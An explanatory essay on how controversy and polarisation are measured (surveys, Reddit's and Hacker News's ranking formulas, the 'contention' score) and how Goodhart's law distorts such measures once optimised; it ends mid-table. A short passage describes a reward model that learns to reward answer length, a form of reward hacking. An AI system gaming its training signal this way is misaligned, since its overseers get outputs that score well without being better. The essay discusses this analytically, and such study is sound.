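# Measuring controversy and disagreement, and what happens when a system optimises the measure

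## What must be settled before disagreement can be given a number

Controversy and disagreement are facts about groups of people: some members take one position on a question and others take a conflicting one. Social scientists have measured them with surveys for decades. Software needs them as numbers too. A ranking algorithm can sort posts only by a score, and a machine-learning model trains only against a numerical target, so engineers have turned words such as "controversial", "divisive" and "polarised" into formulas over votes, polls, rankings, social networks and ratings. The formulas do not all capture the same thing, and a post that scores near the top on one can score near the bottom on another. (Machine-learning researchers also compute the disagreement among the models of an ensemble, a set of models that learn the same task, to choose training data; that is a technical quantity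 and not a fact about people.)

An imaginary post on a programming forum proposes a shorter way to write error checks in the programming language Go, and it has 520 upvotes and 480 downvotes. The near-even split suggests that the post is controversial, and Reddit's formula for its "controversial" listing, which uses only the two vote totals, would score it high. But the totals leave five things open: whose opinions count, what act expresses an opinion, how to treat people who have none, whether strength of feeling matters, and whether it matters if the same people always end up on the same side.

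### Five choices

A dispute over error handling in the Go programming language shows how much a measure of disagreement depends on whose opinions are counted. *On/No Syntactic Support for Error Handling* (Griesemer, 2025) explains why the Go team gave up on changing this part of the language. Wordy error handling had topped the complaints in the team's annual user surveys for years. Yet on GitHub, where developers discuss changes to Go, a 2019 proposal to shorten it drew almost 900 comments and strong opposition, and later proposals never came near a consensus. At a 2025 conference, every Go user whom team members asked wanted the language left alone, so a controversy score based on their answers would have been zero. Griesemer granted that this group was too small to be representative, but thought it might be a different set of people from those on GitHub. Part of the gap between the surveys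 and the other responses also comes from the question asked, since someone can complain about wordy code without wanting new syntax.

A measure of disagreement depends on which population and which questions are chosen. Gun control, for example, is controversial in the United States but barely debated in Denmark (*Apolitical Intelligence?*, 2023). *Is Climate Change Controversial?* (2017) allows for such differences by defining its measure, contention, for a named population. Contention is the probability that two people drawn at random from that population hold conflicting positions. The choice of questions matters too. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman, 2026) combined surveys of 2.13 million people in 155 countries and scored each person on five dimensions of political attitude. Iraq is at the 15th percentile of countries for division over social issues and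 the 61st for economic issues, so a questionnaire on those two subjects alone would make Iraqis look fairly united. But Iraq is at the 88th percentile for division over both commitment to democracy and the role of religion in government.

The next thing to settle is which act counts as expressing an opinion. It might be a vote, a poll answer, a ranking, a tie to another user or a rating, but each is only indirect evidence of what someone thinks. An upvote can mean "I agree" or "more people should see this". *Thoughts on voting as approve/disapprove and agree/disagree*, a comment on the discussion forum LessWrong, criticised many readers there for upvoting only what they already believe, and discussed splitting the vote into one for approval and one for agreement, which LessWrong later did. On a site with a single vote, a split of 520 to 480 could reflect a real dispute about Go, or a general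 view that the idea is fine but the post is badly written.

Polls help by asking people directly, but the wording of a question can itself create a split in the answers. In *Have Americans' Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson (1996) warned that an even split is as likely to reflect the framing of the question as any polarisation, in part because survey designers try to write questions that spread out the answers. In their example, the National Election Study, a long-running American survey, changed its abortion question in 1980 and asked both versions that year. The new wording pushed the answers slightly further apart.

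The result also depends on how people who express nothing are counted. Suppose 3,000 more readers saw the Go post and did not vote. If an upvote scores +1 and a downvote −1, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) among the 1,000 voters is 0.998, out of a maximum of 1. Counting the 3,000 silent readers as zeros, as if they were moderates, lowers it to 0.25.

DiMaggio and colleagues faced this choice with "don't know" answers and left them out, reasoning that lack of knowledge or interest does not make a person's views moderate. But they recognised that if more moderates answered "don't know" over the years, the remaining answers would spread out even if nobody had become more extreme. So they checked 35 survey questions and found that the share of "don't know" answers rose over time on five and fell on one. Website operators can rarely run a check like this, because they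 cannot distinguish readers who have no view from those who simply have no account.

The fourth choice is how to treat strength of feeling, which an up-or-down vote does not record. On a seven-point scale, opinion splits 50 to 50 around the midpoint whether half the respondents choose 3 and half choose 5, or half choose 1 and half choose 7, but the variance is 1 in the first case and 9 in the second. DiMaggio and colleagues define polarisation by the distance between opinions, and the balance between agreement and disagreement determines it only when a question allows just two answers. Other writers do count balance. In *Understanding Polarization*, Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017) distinguish nine senses of the word, including the spread of opinion over the whole population and the equality in size of the opposing camps. For any two of the nine, they can construct a case in which one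 rises while the other stays the same or falls. *Is Climate Change Controversial?* treats the number of people who care about a question as a possible second dimension of controversy, which it calls importance.

### Two questions that both split 50 to 50

The last choice is the easiest to overlook because no single question reveals it. Suppose the forum has 500 long-standing members and 500 new ones, and the site asks them two questions.

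| Question | Old members for / against | New members for / against | Total for / against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old page layout? | 500 / 0 | 0 / 500 | 500 / 500 |
| Indent code with tabs? | 250 / 250 | 250 / 250 | 500 / 500 |

Any formula that uses only the totals gives both questions the same score. But the layout question divides the forum between fixed groups, so a member's joining date perfectly predicts their answer, whereas it doesn't help predict their answer on tabs.

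The same split on each of several questions can divide a population in different ways. Baldassarri and Gelman (2008), in *Partisans without Constraint*, imagine a population in which half the people prefer green and half yellow, and half prefer circles and half triangles. If the two preferences are independent, a quarter of the population falls into each of the four combinations. If they line up perfectly, half the people like green circles and the other half like yellow triangles, but the split on each question is still half and half.

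If a population splits evenly between two answers on each of two questions, two people drawn at random disagree, on average, about one of them, whether tastes are independent or aligned. With independent tastes, half of all pairs disagree about exactly one question. With perfectly aligned tastes, half of all pairs agree on both questions and the other half disagree on both. With ten questions, about one pair in a thousand disagrees on all ten under independence, compared with one pair in two under perfect alignment.

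The same effect appears when opinions are matters of degree. Suppose views on each of *k* issues have variance 1 across people, and every two issues correlate at *r*. The variance of people's average positions is then (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. For the four issues that Baldassarri and Gelman use, it rises from 0.25 at *r* = 0 to 1 at *r* = 1. More people hold extreme positions overall, although the spread of views on each issue stays the same.

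The case for including alignment between issues in a measure of controversy comes from pluralist political theory, which holds that a society can live with a great deal of conflict as long as opponents on one question are allies on another. DiMaggio and colleagues picture a world where everyone takes an extreme position on every question and picks the side by coin flip. Every question would look maximally polarised, but they argue that the result would be "gridlock, not civil strife". They present this as an intuition that is testable in principle, and do not test it. A site's operators may reasonably ignore alignment if they only want to know which threads will turn into arguments tonight, but not if they worry about members hardening into two camps.

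Anyone who wants to count alignment must say which groups they mean. Bramson and colleagues distinguish groups that the analyst finds inside the opinion data, as clusters of similar answers, from groups defined by outside characteristics, such as region or level of education. The two methods can divide the same population quite differently. In American data, the choice of groups affects how much alignment appears to have grown. Baldassarri and Gelman found that between 1972 and 2004 the correlation between people's opinions and their party rose by about 0.05 per decade, while the correlations between one opinion and another hardly grew.

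The United States is a poor guide to other countries here. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate a median correlation of 0.01 between a person's social and economic positions across 96 countries, and the American figure, 0.54, is the highest. The pattern can vary by subject even within one parliament. *Issue-Specific Polarization and Cohesion in a Multi-Party Legislature* (2026) reports that tax and revenue bills divided two disciplined major parties from each other, while social issues also divided members within each party. Researchers differ on the fifth choice too. *Mass Polarization across Time and Space* (Mehlhaff, 2025) defines polarisation as a property of the relations between groups, while Ibrahim and colleagues define it as the spread of a public's preferences and report alignment separately.

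### From measure to objective

A measure is a rule that turns observations, such as votes, into a number meant to stand for a social fact. An objective is a number that someone builds or trains a system to raise or lower. One formula can serve as both. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) draw a similar distinction in a footnote to *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They call a mapping from states of the world to numbers a measure, and call it a "metric" once people use it to make decisions.

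DiMaggio and colleagues computed variances after the interviews were over, so their measurement could not change an answer given in 1974. But when a forum sorts its front page by a controversy score, the sorting changes which posts people see and vote on and, once they notice it, what they write. This happens whether the site wants more controversy, for a "controversial" tab, or less, for a calmer feed.

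Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once it becomes an objective. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing on monetary policy in 1975, made the narrower claim that an observed statistical pattern is liable to break down once people put pressure on it "for control purposes". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the later rewording and Marilyn Strathern with making it popular. Under the closely related Campbell's law, the pressure also distorts the social process being measured. On a forum, the discussions would get worse as well as the measure.

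Scott Garrabrant's 2017 blog post *Goodhart Taxonomy* divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which he and Manheim developed further. In each invented example below, the goal is to find things people really disagree about.

| Variant | What goes wrong | An example with controversy |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high measure also selects for the error in it. | A site looks for evenly split posts. A post that 70% of readers like still comes out 2 to 2 on four votes about a quarter of the time, so tiny threads crowd the list. |
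| Extremal | Extreme values of the measure occur in conditions where its usual link to the goal fails. | Long threads usually contain an argument, but the longest of all are match-day chats among fans of one team. |
| Causal | Someone raises the measure by a route that does not affect the goal. | A polling team rewords a question until the answers split evenly. Nobody has changed their mind. |
| Adversarial | People with other goals learn what the measure is and exploit it. | Campaigners who want a post on the "controversial" page vote for whichever side is behind. |

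The regressional variant of Goodhart's law is the mildest, and only a perfect measure avoids it. The measure can be written as *M* = *G* + noise, where *G* is the true quantity. If *G* and the noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a post that scores four points above average on *M* is, on average, only two points above average on *G*. The highest-scoring post still has the highest expected *G*. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this does not feel like what the original law was about, which seems fair, since the relationship between *M* and *G* has not collapsed. It also finds the "adversarial" category too broad to be very useful.

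Causal errors are easy to build into a trained system. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) supposes that informative answers from a language model tend to be both longer and better. A reward model, which scores answers during training, may then learn to reward length, in which case selecting answers by its score produces longer answers that are no better.

The damage depends partly on how large the errors can be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) starts from the same equation and changes only the distribution of the errors. If they are normally distributed, the effect stays weak. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, enormous errors are rare but not negligible, and among the highest-scoring items a higher score goes with a lower true value. Vote counts could plausibly behave this way on a site where an organised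 campaign occasionally adds several thousand votes to one thread. The threads at the top of that site's "controversial" page would then tend to be less disputed than those ranked somewhat lower.

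## Vote-count formulas on Reddit and Hacker News

Reddit is a network of forums, called subreddits, where members can vote each post and comment up or down. Wang, Zhu and Yang (2023), in *ControversialQA*, give the formula behind its "controversial" listing and cite the archived copy of the code that Reddit once published:

*score* = *magnitude*^*balance*

Magnitude is the total number of votes, for and against. Balance is the smaller side's votes divided by the larger side's, so it runs from 0 for a one-sided vote to 1 for an even split. If either side has no votes, the score is 0.

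A post with 50 upvotes and 50 downvotes has a magnitude of 100 and a balance of 1, so its score is 100 to the power 1, or 100. A post with 600 upvotes and 400 downvotes has ten times as many votes but a balance of only 2/3, so its score is 1,000 to the power 2/3, which is also 100. A post with 900 upvotes and 100 downvotes has a balance of 1/9 and scores about 2.15. The imaginary post about Go, with 520 upvotes and 480 downvotes, scores about 588.

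Because balance is the exponent, it affects the score far more than the number of votes does. An evenly split post needs 100 votes to score 100. At two to one it needs 10,000, and at three to one it needs a million. Lopsided posts therefore rarely get near the top of the "controversial" page, however many people vote on them. This includes posts that almost everyone dislikes, so the page is a poor way to find a forum's most hated opinions. A post with 5 upvotes and 200 downvotes, for example, scores 1.14.

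The formula also determines how much the number of votes counts relative to how evenly they split. It gives 100 votes split 50–50 exactly the same score as 1,000 votes split 60–40. Someone could reasonably consider the larger vote more controversial, and a different exponent would rank it higher.

Wang and colleagues used Reddit's listing to collect the most controversial answer to each of nearly 10,000 questions on r/AskReddit, a subreddit for open-ended questions. These answers included a complaint about gift cards as Christmas presents, a remark that the TV series *Breaking Bad* gets slow, and a claim that the 9/11 attacks were "an inside job". The votes on all three look alike, although the first two are matters of taste and the third is a conspiracy theory. Three people also labelled the sentiment of 500 question-and-answer pairs, and their labels did not correlate strongly with controversy,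 so the score does not just detect angry language.

Lemmy, open-source software for running Reddit-like forums, uses the same formula, including the rule that a post with only upvotes or only downvotes scores 0. It is unclear whether Reddit still uses it. When Hessel and Lee asked Reddit how its controversial ranking worked, the company was unable to provide details (*Something's Brewing! Early Prediction of Controversy-causing Posts from Discussion Features*, 2019). More recently, Chan, Choi and colleagues had to audit Reddit's r/popular feed from the outside because its ranking method is proprietary (*Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*).

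As a substitute, Hessel and Lee made their own labels. In each of six subreddits, they took posts with at least 30 comments, sorted them by the share of votes that were upvotes, dropped the few below 50%, and labelled the bottom quarter of the rest "controversial". Their labels agreed closely with Reddit's own listing, although they left out some communities where the match was worse, such as r/PoliticalDiscussion. The posts they labelled controversial averaged 66% to 72% upvotes, depending on the subreddit. Most posts get mostly upvotes, so a "controversial" post in an ordinary subreddit may well be one that two thirds of voters upvoted.

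### An earlier formula that ignores size

Reddit's code once contained a different rule. Nolte (2017), in *Reddit Ranking Algorithm (2012)*, a translation of the ranking code into the programming language PHP, divides the total number of votes by the difference between the two sides:

*score* = (*upvotes* + *downvotes*) / max(|*upvotes* − *downvotes*|, 1)

The "max" sets the difference to at least 1, which prevents division by zero when the vote is tied. A post with 600 upvotes and 400 downvotes scores 1,000/200 = 5, and so does a post with 3 upvotes and 2 downvotes. Unless the vote is tied, the score equals (1 + *balance*)/(1 − *balance*), so it does not depend on the number of voters.

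The Go post scores 25 under this formula, and so does a post with 13 upvotes and 12 downvotes. But the second score is much weaker evidence about the forum. Even if voters were a random sample of readers, 25 votes would estimate the share of upvotes only to within about 20 percentage points either way, compared with about 3 points for 1,000 votes. So posts with few votes would crowd a list sorted by this score, as in the regressional example of Goodhart's law.

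Another problem is that a couple of votes can sharply change the score of a tied post. A post with 50 votes on each side scores 100, and two more upvotes bring it down to 51. Under the later formula, the same two votes lower the score only from 100 to about 85.

### The dagger on comments

Reddit also marks individual comments as controversial, with a small dagger next to the score. Jasser, Scheinert and colleagues (2020), in *Controversial Information Spreads Faster and Further in Reddit*, found the rule in another file of the archived code. A comment gets the mark if it has at least 7 votes and a vote ratio strictly between 0.4 and 0.6. They describe this as the ratio of upvotes to downvotes, but an even split would then have a ratio of 1 and would not qualify. The rule makes sense only if the ratio is upvotes to total votes.

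On that reading, a comment with 4 upvotes and 3 downvotes gets a dagger. A comment with 600 upvotes and 400 downvotes does not, because its upvote share is exactly 0.6. One more downvote would give it a dagger. The table compares the three rules on the same votes.

| Votes up / down | Earlier score | Later score | Dagger, for a comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 2 | 5 | 2.9 | No |
| 4 / 3 | 7 | 4.3 | Yes |
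| 13 / 12 | 25 | 19.5 | Yes |
| 50 / 50 | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| 520 / 480 | 25 | 588 | Yes |
| 600 / 400 | 5 | 100 | No |
| 900 / 100 | 1.25 | 2.15 | No |

The dagger is useful because Reddit shows readers only a comment's net score. A score of 3 could mean 3 upvotes and no downvotes, or 53 upvotes and 50 downvotes. *X-Posts Explained* (Guimarães and Weikum, 2021) reproduces a comment with a net score of 3 and a dagger, from a thread about the climate activist Greta Thunberg. The comment dismissed Thunberg for having no scientific education.

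Guimarães and Weikum studied comments with Reddit's controversy dagger or a net score of −4 or lower, in subreddits about US politics, world news, relationships and soccer. Many of the comments touched on a polarising topic, especially in US politics, while others were off topic or mentioned a particular player or club. Trolling was not the usual explanation. A dagger can therefore reflect a dispute about Israel, about the footballer Mesut Özil, or about whether a comment belongs in the thread.

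Whether a comment gets a dagger depends heavily on who is in the forum. In the 2016 sample from the US politics subreddit, 150,456 comments had a dagger and 95,841 had a score of −4 or lower, with 19,574 in both groups. In the 2017 sample, comments with a score of −4 or lower outnumbered those with a dagger, 34,917 to 23,642. One possible reason is that the subreddit became more one-sided after the 2016 election. An opinion that half the country holds will not get a dagger in a forum where almost nobody holds it, because the members vote it down.

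### Does controversy make a thread grow?

Jasser and colleagues used the dagger to test whether controversial discussions spread further. They started with a collection of posts related to cybersecurity, many from subreddits for PC enthusiasts and Android users, and kept the 47,940 with at least 100 comments. They counted a thread as "controversially initiated" if a direct reply to the post, written before commenting peaked, got a dagger. That gave them 23,101 controversial threads and 24,839 others.

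The controversial threads tended to have more comments, more participants and higher peaks of activity. The largest had about 60,000 comments, while none of the others passed 25,000. Threads were largest when most of their flagged comments came in the first quarter of the growth period. Jasser and colleagues concluded that people who want to spread a message would benefit from making it controversial.

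But the 60,000-comment thread was a giveaway of a personal computer. The comments with daggers included "Give it to meech Im poor" and "please pick me I never win anything". The largest thread in the other group, with around 23,000 comments, was also a computer giveaway. The prize explains why both threads were so big, and the split votes in the first probably had more to do with whether begging deserves an upvote than with any question of substance. *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts* (Seckin, Truong and colleagues, 2025) counts a post as controversial if people would be likely to argue about its topic, which would exclude such comments.

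The finding is also partly circular. A comment needs seven votes before it can get a dagger, and busy threads have more voters. They also have more comments, and one dagger puts the whole thread in the controversial group. If every early reply had a 1% chance of getting a dagger, whatever the thread was about, a thread with 20 early replies would have an 18% chance of counting as controversial, and a thread with 200 would have an 87% chance. The controversial group would then contain bigger threads even if controversy had no effect on growth.

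Restricting the test to early comments does not solve this. Jasser and colleagues required the comment to be early, but they took the dagger from Reddit's final data, and the votes behind it could have come much later. If a thread becomes huge for some other reason, the newcomers also vote on its early comments. A better test would compare threads that had the same number of comments and votes when one of them got its first dagger. Outsiders cannot run that test because Reddit does not publish when votes were cast.

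Hessel and Lee also found that posts with a higher share of upvotes got more comments, the opposite of the pattern for replies. They thought this unsurprising, since Reddit shows highly rated posts to more people. The two results are compatible because one is about votes on replies and the other is about votes on the original post. But in both cases Reddit's rules produce at least part of the correlation, and neither result shows how much people talk about something because they disagree about it.

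### What a downvote means

A member of the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), where people discuss how to do the most good, applied Reddit's formula to about 5,000 of the site's posts from before April 2021. Most scores were low. The monthly average spiked several times in 2016 and 2018 and then declined. Many of the highest-scoring posts criticised organisations, individual people or the community's norms, though the analyst had expected partisan political topics to score highest.

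A commenter pointed out that the averages depended heavily on whether a post had any downvotes. A post with 50 upvotes and no downvotes scores 0. One downvote raises the score to 1.08, but a second adds only 0.09, and ten in total bring it to 2.27. A post with both upvotes and downvotes always scores at least 1, so the averages below 1 that the graph often showed mean that many posts had no downvotes.

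If 100 posts have 50 upvotes each and 20 of them also have one downvote, the average controversy score is about 0.22. If 60 of them have one downvote, the average is about 0.65. Forty extra downvotes, against 5,000 upvotes in total, have tripled the forum's measured controversy. The commenter suspected that Reddit uses the score only to rank posts, where the jump is harmless. Without the special rule, every one-sided post would score 1, which is still below every post with votes on both sides.

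Another commenter raised the more basic objection that a downvote need not mean disagreement. This person downvoted a post only when they thought it "should not have been written in the first place", and often upvoted posts they disagreed with. If many members vote that way, the formula finds disputes over whether a post belongs on the site, and it can miss a post whose argument divides readers evenly. That might explain why so many of the top posts criticised people and organisations. The commenter suggested asking a random sample of voters for their reasons, which would have been a better way to find out what the votes meant than any change to the formula.

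The EA Forum also changed its voting rules in late 2018, around the time the decline in controversy began. It introduced "strong" upvotes and gave some members' votes double weight. These changes may explain some of the decline, but the analysis does not separate their effect from other causes.

Someone proposed dividing a post's votes by the number of people who had viewed it, to account for readers who don't vote. A commenter with access to the view counts objected that publishing them would lead authors to write for views, an example of Goodhart's law. The commenter had found views to be a poor guide to quality and expected that rewarding them would make posts worse.

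In 2022 LessWrong and the EA Forum split the vote on comments into an overall vote and an agreement vote. Only the overall vote affects the comment's position and its author's karma (the site's reputation points).

Overall votes and agreement votes can give opposite results for the same comment. Suppose a careful comment defends an unpopular view and gets 55 upvotes and 5 downvotes overall, while 30 readers agree with it and 30 disagree. Reddit's formula gives 1.45 from the overall votes and 60 from the agreement votes. For a rude comment that states the obvious, the overall votes could easily give the higher score.

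Even with a separate button for agreement, some people will keep upvoting whatever they agree with. But there is little to gain from faking agreement votes as long as they don't affect ranking. That would change if a site used them to build a "most disputed" page.

### How to move Reddit's scores

Under the later formula, a vote for the smaller side always raises a post's score. A vote for the larger side adds to the magnitude but lowers the score on any post with more than a couple of votes. A post with 600 upvotes and 400 downvotes scores 100. One more downvote raises that to about 101.2, while one more upvote lowers it to about 99.3. Two hundred more downvotes would make the sides equal and raise the score to 1,200. Downvoting a popular post to bury it therefore also moves it up the "controversial" page.

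An author can help keep a post off that page by getting supporters to upvote it. If 25 friends upvote a post with 50 votes on each side, its controversy score drops from 100 to 25, even though nobody has changed their mind about the post.

An author can get a post onto the page without any real disagreement. Twenty accounts that cast 10 upvotes and 10 downvotes give a post a score of 20, slightly more than a post with 700 upvotes and 300 downvotes. Exploiting the earlier formula takes even fewer accounts. Twelve accounts split evenly give a post a score of 12, which is higher than the score from a genuine vote of 550 to 450. A single account can remove the dagger from a comment with 4 upvotes and 3 downvotes by adding one upvote.

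Exposure also raises the score. If a place at the top of the "controversial" page gives an evenly split post ten times as many votes, and the split stays even, its score rises tenfold. Posts that get an early lead can therefore keep it without being more divisive than the posts below them.

Reddit blurs its voting figures to defend against manipulation, which it calls "vote fuzzing". Hessel and Lee therefore had to request each post's share of upvotes ten times and average the answers, and they discarded posts whose answers varied too much. The Daily Dot, an online news outlet, reported on an earlier change, when Reddit replaced its separate counts of upvotes and downvotes with a percentage. Fake downvotes had pushed the most popular posts towards 55% approval in the old display, so a controversy formula applied to those counts would have ranked widely liked posts near the top. But the percentage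 hid the number of voters, so a post with one upvote looked the same as a post with 20, and one user complained about not knowing what content was controversial.

Yarosh (2017) describes how the volunteer moderators who run each subreddit can hide the downvote button, often because they want members to downvote irrelevant material and not opinions they dislike. Members can still downvote outside the standard interface, so a few downvotes may get through. But most posts will have none, and their controversy score will be 0 however much the members disagree.

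### Hacker News: more comments than votes

Hacker News, a technology forum run by the start-up investor Y Combinator, has no downvote for stories, so it cannot measure how evenly votes are split. Instead, it identifies stories with more comments than upvotes and moves them down the front page to prevent "flamewars", which are long and hostile arguments. Reddit's "controversial" page, by contrast, collects disputed posts for readers who want them.

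The basic ranking favours votes and recency. *Inside the news.yc ranking formula (2009)* describes the published code, which raises votes to a power below one and divides them by the story's age raised to a power above one. In November 2013 the blogger Ken Shirriff, in *How Hacker News ranking really works*, checked the live site against the code by recording the top 60 stories every minute. Their order mostly fitted this formula:

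*score* = (*votes* − 1)^0.8 / (*age in hours* + 2)^1.8 × *penalties*

Stories that ranked far below their expected place had presumably been penalised. In the published code, the controversy penalty multiplies a story's score by (*votes*/*comments*)² if the story has more than 20 comments and more comments than upvotes. Shirriff found that the live site applied the penalty only once a story had 40 comments, and suspected that it cubed the ratio instead of squaring it.

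A three-hour-old story with 61 upvotes and 122 comments scores about 1.46 without penalties. That would have put it second at one moment Shirriff recorded, when the top ten scores ranged from 2.8 down to about 0.5. The squared penalty cuts the score to 0.37 and the cubed penalty cuts it to 0.18, and either would have removed the story from the top ten. Because the formula raises votes to the power 0.8, the cubed penalty's cut to one eighth has the same effect as counting each vote as about 7% of a vote.

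The threshold makes the drop sudden. Shirriff saw an article about Google's Chromebook laptops fall from 5th place to 22nd the moment it reached 40 comments. A post introducing a service for getting health records from doctors dropped from 17th place to outside the top 60.

Comparing comments with upvotes is a weak way to detect flamewars, because people also comment on a new product to ask how it works, report a bug or offer congratulations. One reader replied to Shirriff that the penalty had hit their posts on gender, even though they thought the discussions were good. A vicious argument under a popular story gets no penalty if the story has more upvotes than comments, say 500 to 400.

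Comments are also easier to accumulate than votes, because each account can upvote a story once but comment on it many times. Suppose a story has 60 upvotes and 50 comments, so it receives no penalty. If ten opponents write seven comments each, hostile or not, the story has 120 comments and the cubed penalty cuts its score to an eighth. Supporters could cancel the penalty with 60 more upvotes, but the site also penalises stories when it detects a "voting ring", a group that votes together. The detector wrongly demoted Shirriff's own article about the ranking.

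Shirriff advised readers not to comment on a story that already had more comments than votes, because they might "kill it off entirely". Readers who follow that advice keep the story visible by staying out of the discussion. The story's author is in a worse position, because answering questions in the thread adds to the comment count.

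## Contention: the chance that two people disagree

*Is Climate Change Controversial?*, by the computer scientists Shiri Dori-Hacohen, Myungha Jang and James Allan, defines contention as the chance that two people picked at random from a population hold conflicting stances. The population includes people with no opinion. Reddit and Hacker News, by contrast, calculate their scores from votes and comments, which leaves out people who read a thread and stay silent.

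### Deriving the formula

In the most general version, a person can hold several stances at once, and only some pairs of stances conflict. Contention is very hard to estimate in this version, so Dori-Hacohen and colleagues assume that each person holds at most one stance and that every stance conflicts with every other. A person with no stance does not conflict with anyone.

Suppose a share *p* of the population is for a proposal, a share *q* is against it, and the rest have no stance. The chance that the first person drawn is for it and the second is against it is *p* × *q*. The reverse order is equally likely, so the chance of a conflict is 2*pq*. (This allows the same person to come up twice, which hardly matters unless the population is tiny.)

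An even split with no abstainers gives 0.5, the highest possible value for two stances, because half of all pairs are on the same side. With *k* stances, the chance of a conflict is the sum of 2*pq* over every pair of different stances. Its maximum is (*k* − 1)/*k*, which occurs when everyone has a stance and the *k* groups are the same size. Dividing by this maximum puts the score on a scale from 0 to 1. For two stances, that means doubling 2*pq*:

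*contention* = 4*pq*

A score of 1 therefore means that two random people disagree half the time, the most possible with two stances. A 60–40 split scores 4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.96, and a 90–10 split scores 0.36. Contention is flatter near the middle than Reddit's balance term, which is 0.67 at 60–40.

If 10% are for, 10% are against and 80% have no stance, contention is 4 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.04, although the people with a stance are evenly split. In general, contention in the whole population equals contention among the people with a stance, multiplied by the square of their share of the population. The share is squared because both people drawn must have a stance. For the imaginary Go post, contention among the 1,000 voters is 0.998, the same as the variance. Adding the 3,000 silent readers lowers the variance to 0.25 and contention to 0.06.

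Contention resembles entropy, a standard measure of how unpredictable a randomly chosen person's answer is. The main difference is that entropy treats "no stance" as one more answer. The table gives entropy as a share of its maximum for three groups.

| For / against / no stance | Contention | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% / 0% | 1 | 0.63 |
| A third each | 0.44 | 1 |
| 10% / 10% / 80% | 0.04 | 0.58 |
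| 50% / 0% / 50% | 0 | 0.63 |

In the last row, half the population supports something and the other half has no view. Nobody disagrees, but entropy is as high as for an even split between supporters and opponents.

The normalisation can distort comparisons between questions with different numbers of answers. If a pollster adds a third answer to an evenly split question and nobody picks it, contention falls from 1 to 0.75. The choice of answers can also reverse a comparison between places. In the 2016 US presidential election, Utah had nearly the lowest contention of any state when only Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton were counted. It had the highest once Dori-Hacohen and colleagues included the other candidates, because Evan McMullin won 21.3% of the vote there.

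Another problem is that answers often lie on a spectrum. Suppose one population is split equally between "agree", "unsure" and "disagree", and another equally between "agree" and "disagree". If "unsure" counts as a full stance, the first scores 0.67 before normalisation and the second only 0.5. If neighbouring answers count as half a conflict, the first population's score drops to 0.44, below the second's. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues suggest such partial conflicts as future work.

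### Scientists, voters and a dress

Dori-Hacohen and colleagues used two surveys by the American pollster Pew Research Center to show that contention depends on the population. In 2014, Pew asked about 2,000 US adults and 3,700 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science the same 13 questions. On evolution, 98% of the scientists said that humans and other living things had evolved over time, while 31% of the adults said that humans and other living things had always existed in their present form. If everyone else in each group gave the opposite answer, contention was 0.08 among the scientists and 0.86 among the adults.

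Climate change and the use of animals in research showed the same pattern, with low contention among scientists and high contention among adults. The two groups had similar levels of contention on offshore drilling, fracking and biofuels.

Low contention among scientists does not show that the evidence has settled a question. Whether to use animals in research is partly a moral question, and scientists may agree on it because many of them depend on such research. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues also list vaccines among the topics on which scientists agree, but Pew asked whether vaccination should be required for all children or left to parents. Someone who is certain that vaccines work could still answer that parents should decide.

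Contention can also be low within each of two groups and high when they are combined. If everyone in one town supports a new road and everyone in an equally large town opposes it, contention is 0 in each town and 1 across both. In the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, contention was 1.00 to two decimal places in the UK as a whole, but 0.16 in Gibraltar, where 95.9% voted to remain.

In Gallup polls from the early 1970s, fewer than 20% of Americans wanted to legalise marijuana, so contention was below 0.64. It rose as support grew, peaked when support passed 50% around 2012, and then began to fall. A successful campaign for an unpopular cause therefore raises contention first and lowers it later, and the score is the same at 30% support as at 70%.

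The results depend heavily on who counts as having no stance. Contention between Trump and Clinton in the 2016 election was 0.89. Counting the estimated 41.1% of eligible voters who did not vote as having no stance lowers it to 0.31, although many non-voters do prefer one of the candidates. The 0.89 figure also seems to include people who voted for other candidates as having no stance, since Clinton won 48.2% of the vote and Trump 46.1%, and 4 × 0.482 × 0.461 is 0.89. Among Clinton and Trump voters alone, contention was almost exactly 1.

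"The Dress" is an even clearer case. In February 2015 a photo of a dress spread around the world because some people saw the dress as black and blue and others as white and gold. More than 37 million people viewed an article about it on the news site BuzzFeed, and about 3.5 million voted in the site's poll. Contention among the voters was 0.88, which corresponds to a split of about two to one. Counting the readers who did not vote as having no stance would lower contention to about 0.008, although nearly all of them must have seen the dress as some colour.

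Dori-Hacohen and colleagues also measured contention on Twitter, by counting tweets with hashtags such as #voteleave and treating all other tweets that day as having no stance. Contention was high throughout among tweets with a stance, but among all tweets it peaked around events such as the presidential debates and election day. Contention among all tweets mostly tracks attention, because it quadruples if the share of tweets that take a side doubles and the balance between the sides stays the same.

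### Importance as a second dimension

Brexit and The Dress were both highly contentious among people who took a side, but Brexit affected the future of several countries, while The Dress was forgotten within weeks. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues therefore propose that controversy has at least two dimensions, contention and importance. They considered using conviction (how strongly people hold their opinions) but thought it would not separate the two cases, because people can feel strongly about the colour of a dress.

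A test of the idea used 52 questions from iSideWith, a website that matches Americans to political candidates and asks how much each issue matters to them. Gun control and abortion scored high on both contention and importance. Incentives for trucks to run on alternative fuels were highly contentious, but users thought them unimportant. Preserving the national parks was fairly important to users but had the lowest contention of the 52, at 0.26.

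Importance is much less well defined than contention. The paper loosely describes it as an issue's impact on the world, but its data are users' ratings of how much they care. The two can differ, since a change to banking rules could affect millions of people who have never heard of it. The paper also gives no formula for combining importance with contention, so it is unclear whether an evenly split question of middling importance is more controversial than a vital one on which 80% of people agree.

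### How a system could raise or lower contention

Suppose a platform trains its feed to reduce contention among its users. On one question, 60% of users are for, 20% are against and 20% have no stance. Contention is 0.48. The table shows what happens if the feed changes the stance of 10% of all users.

| Change | New contention |
|---|---|
| Supporters lose interest and have no stance | 0.40 |
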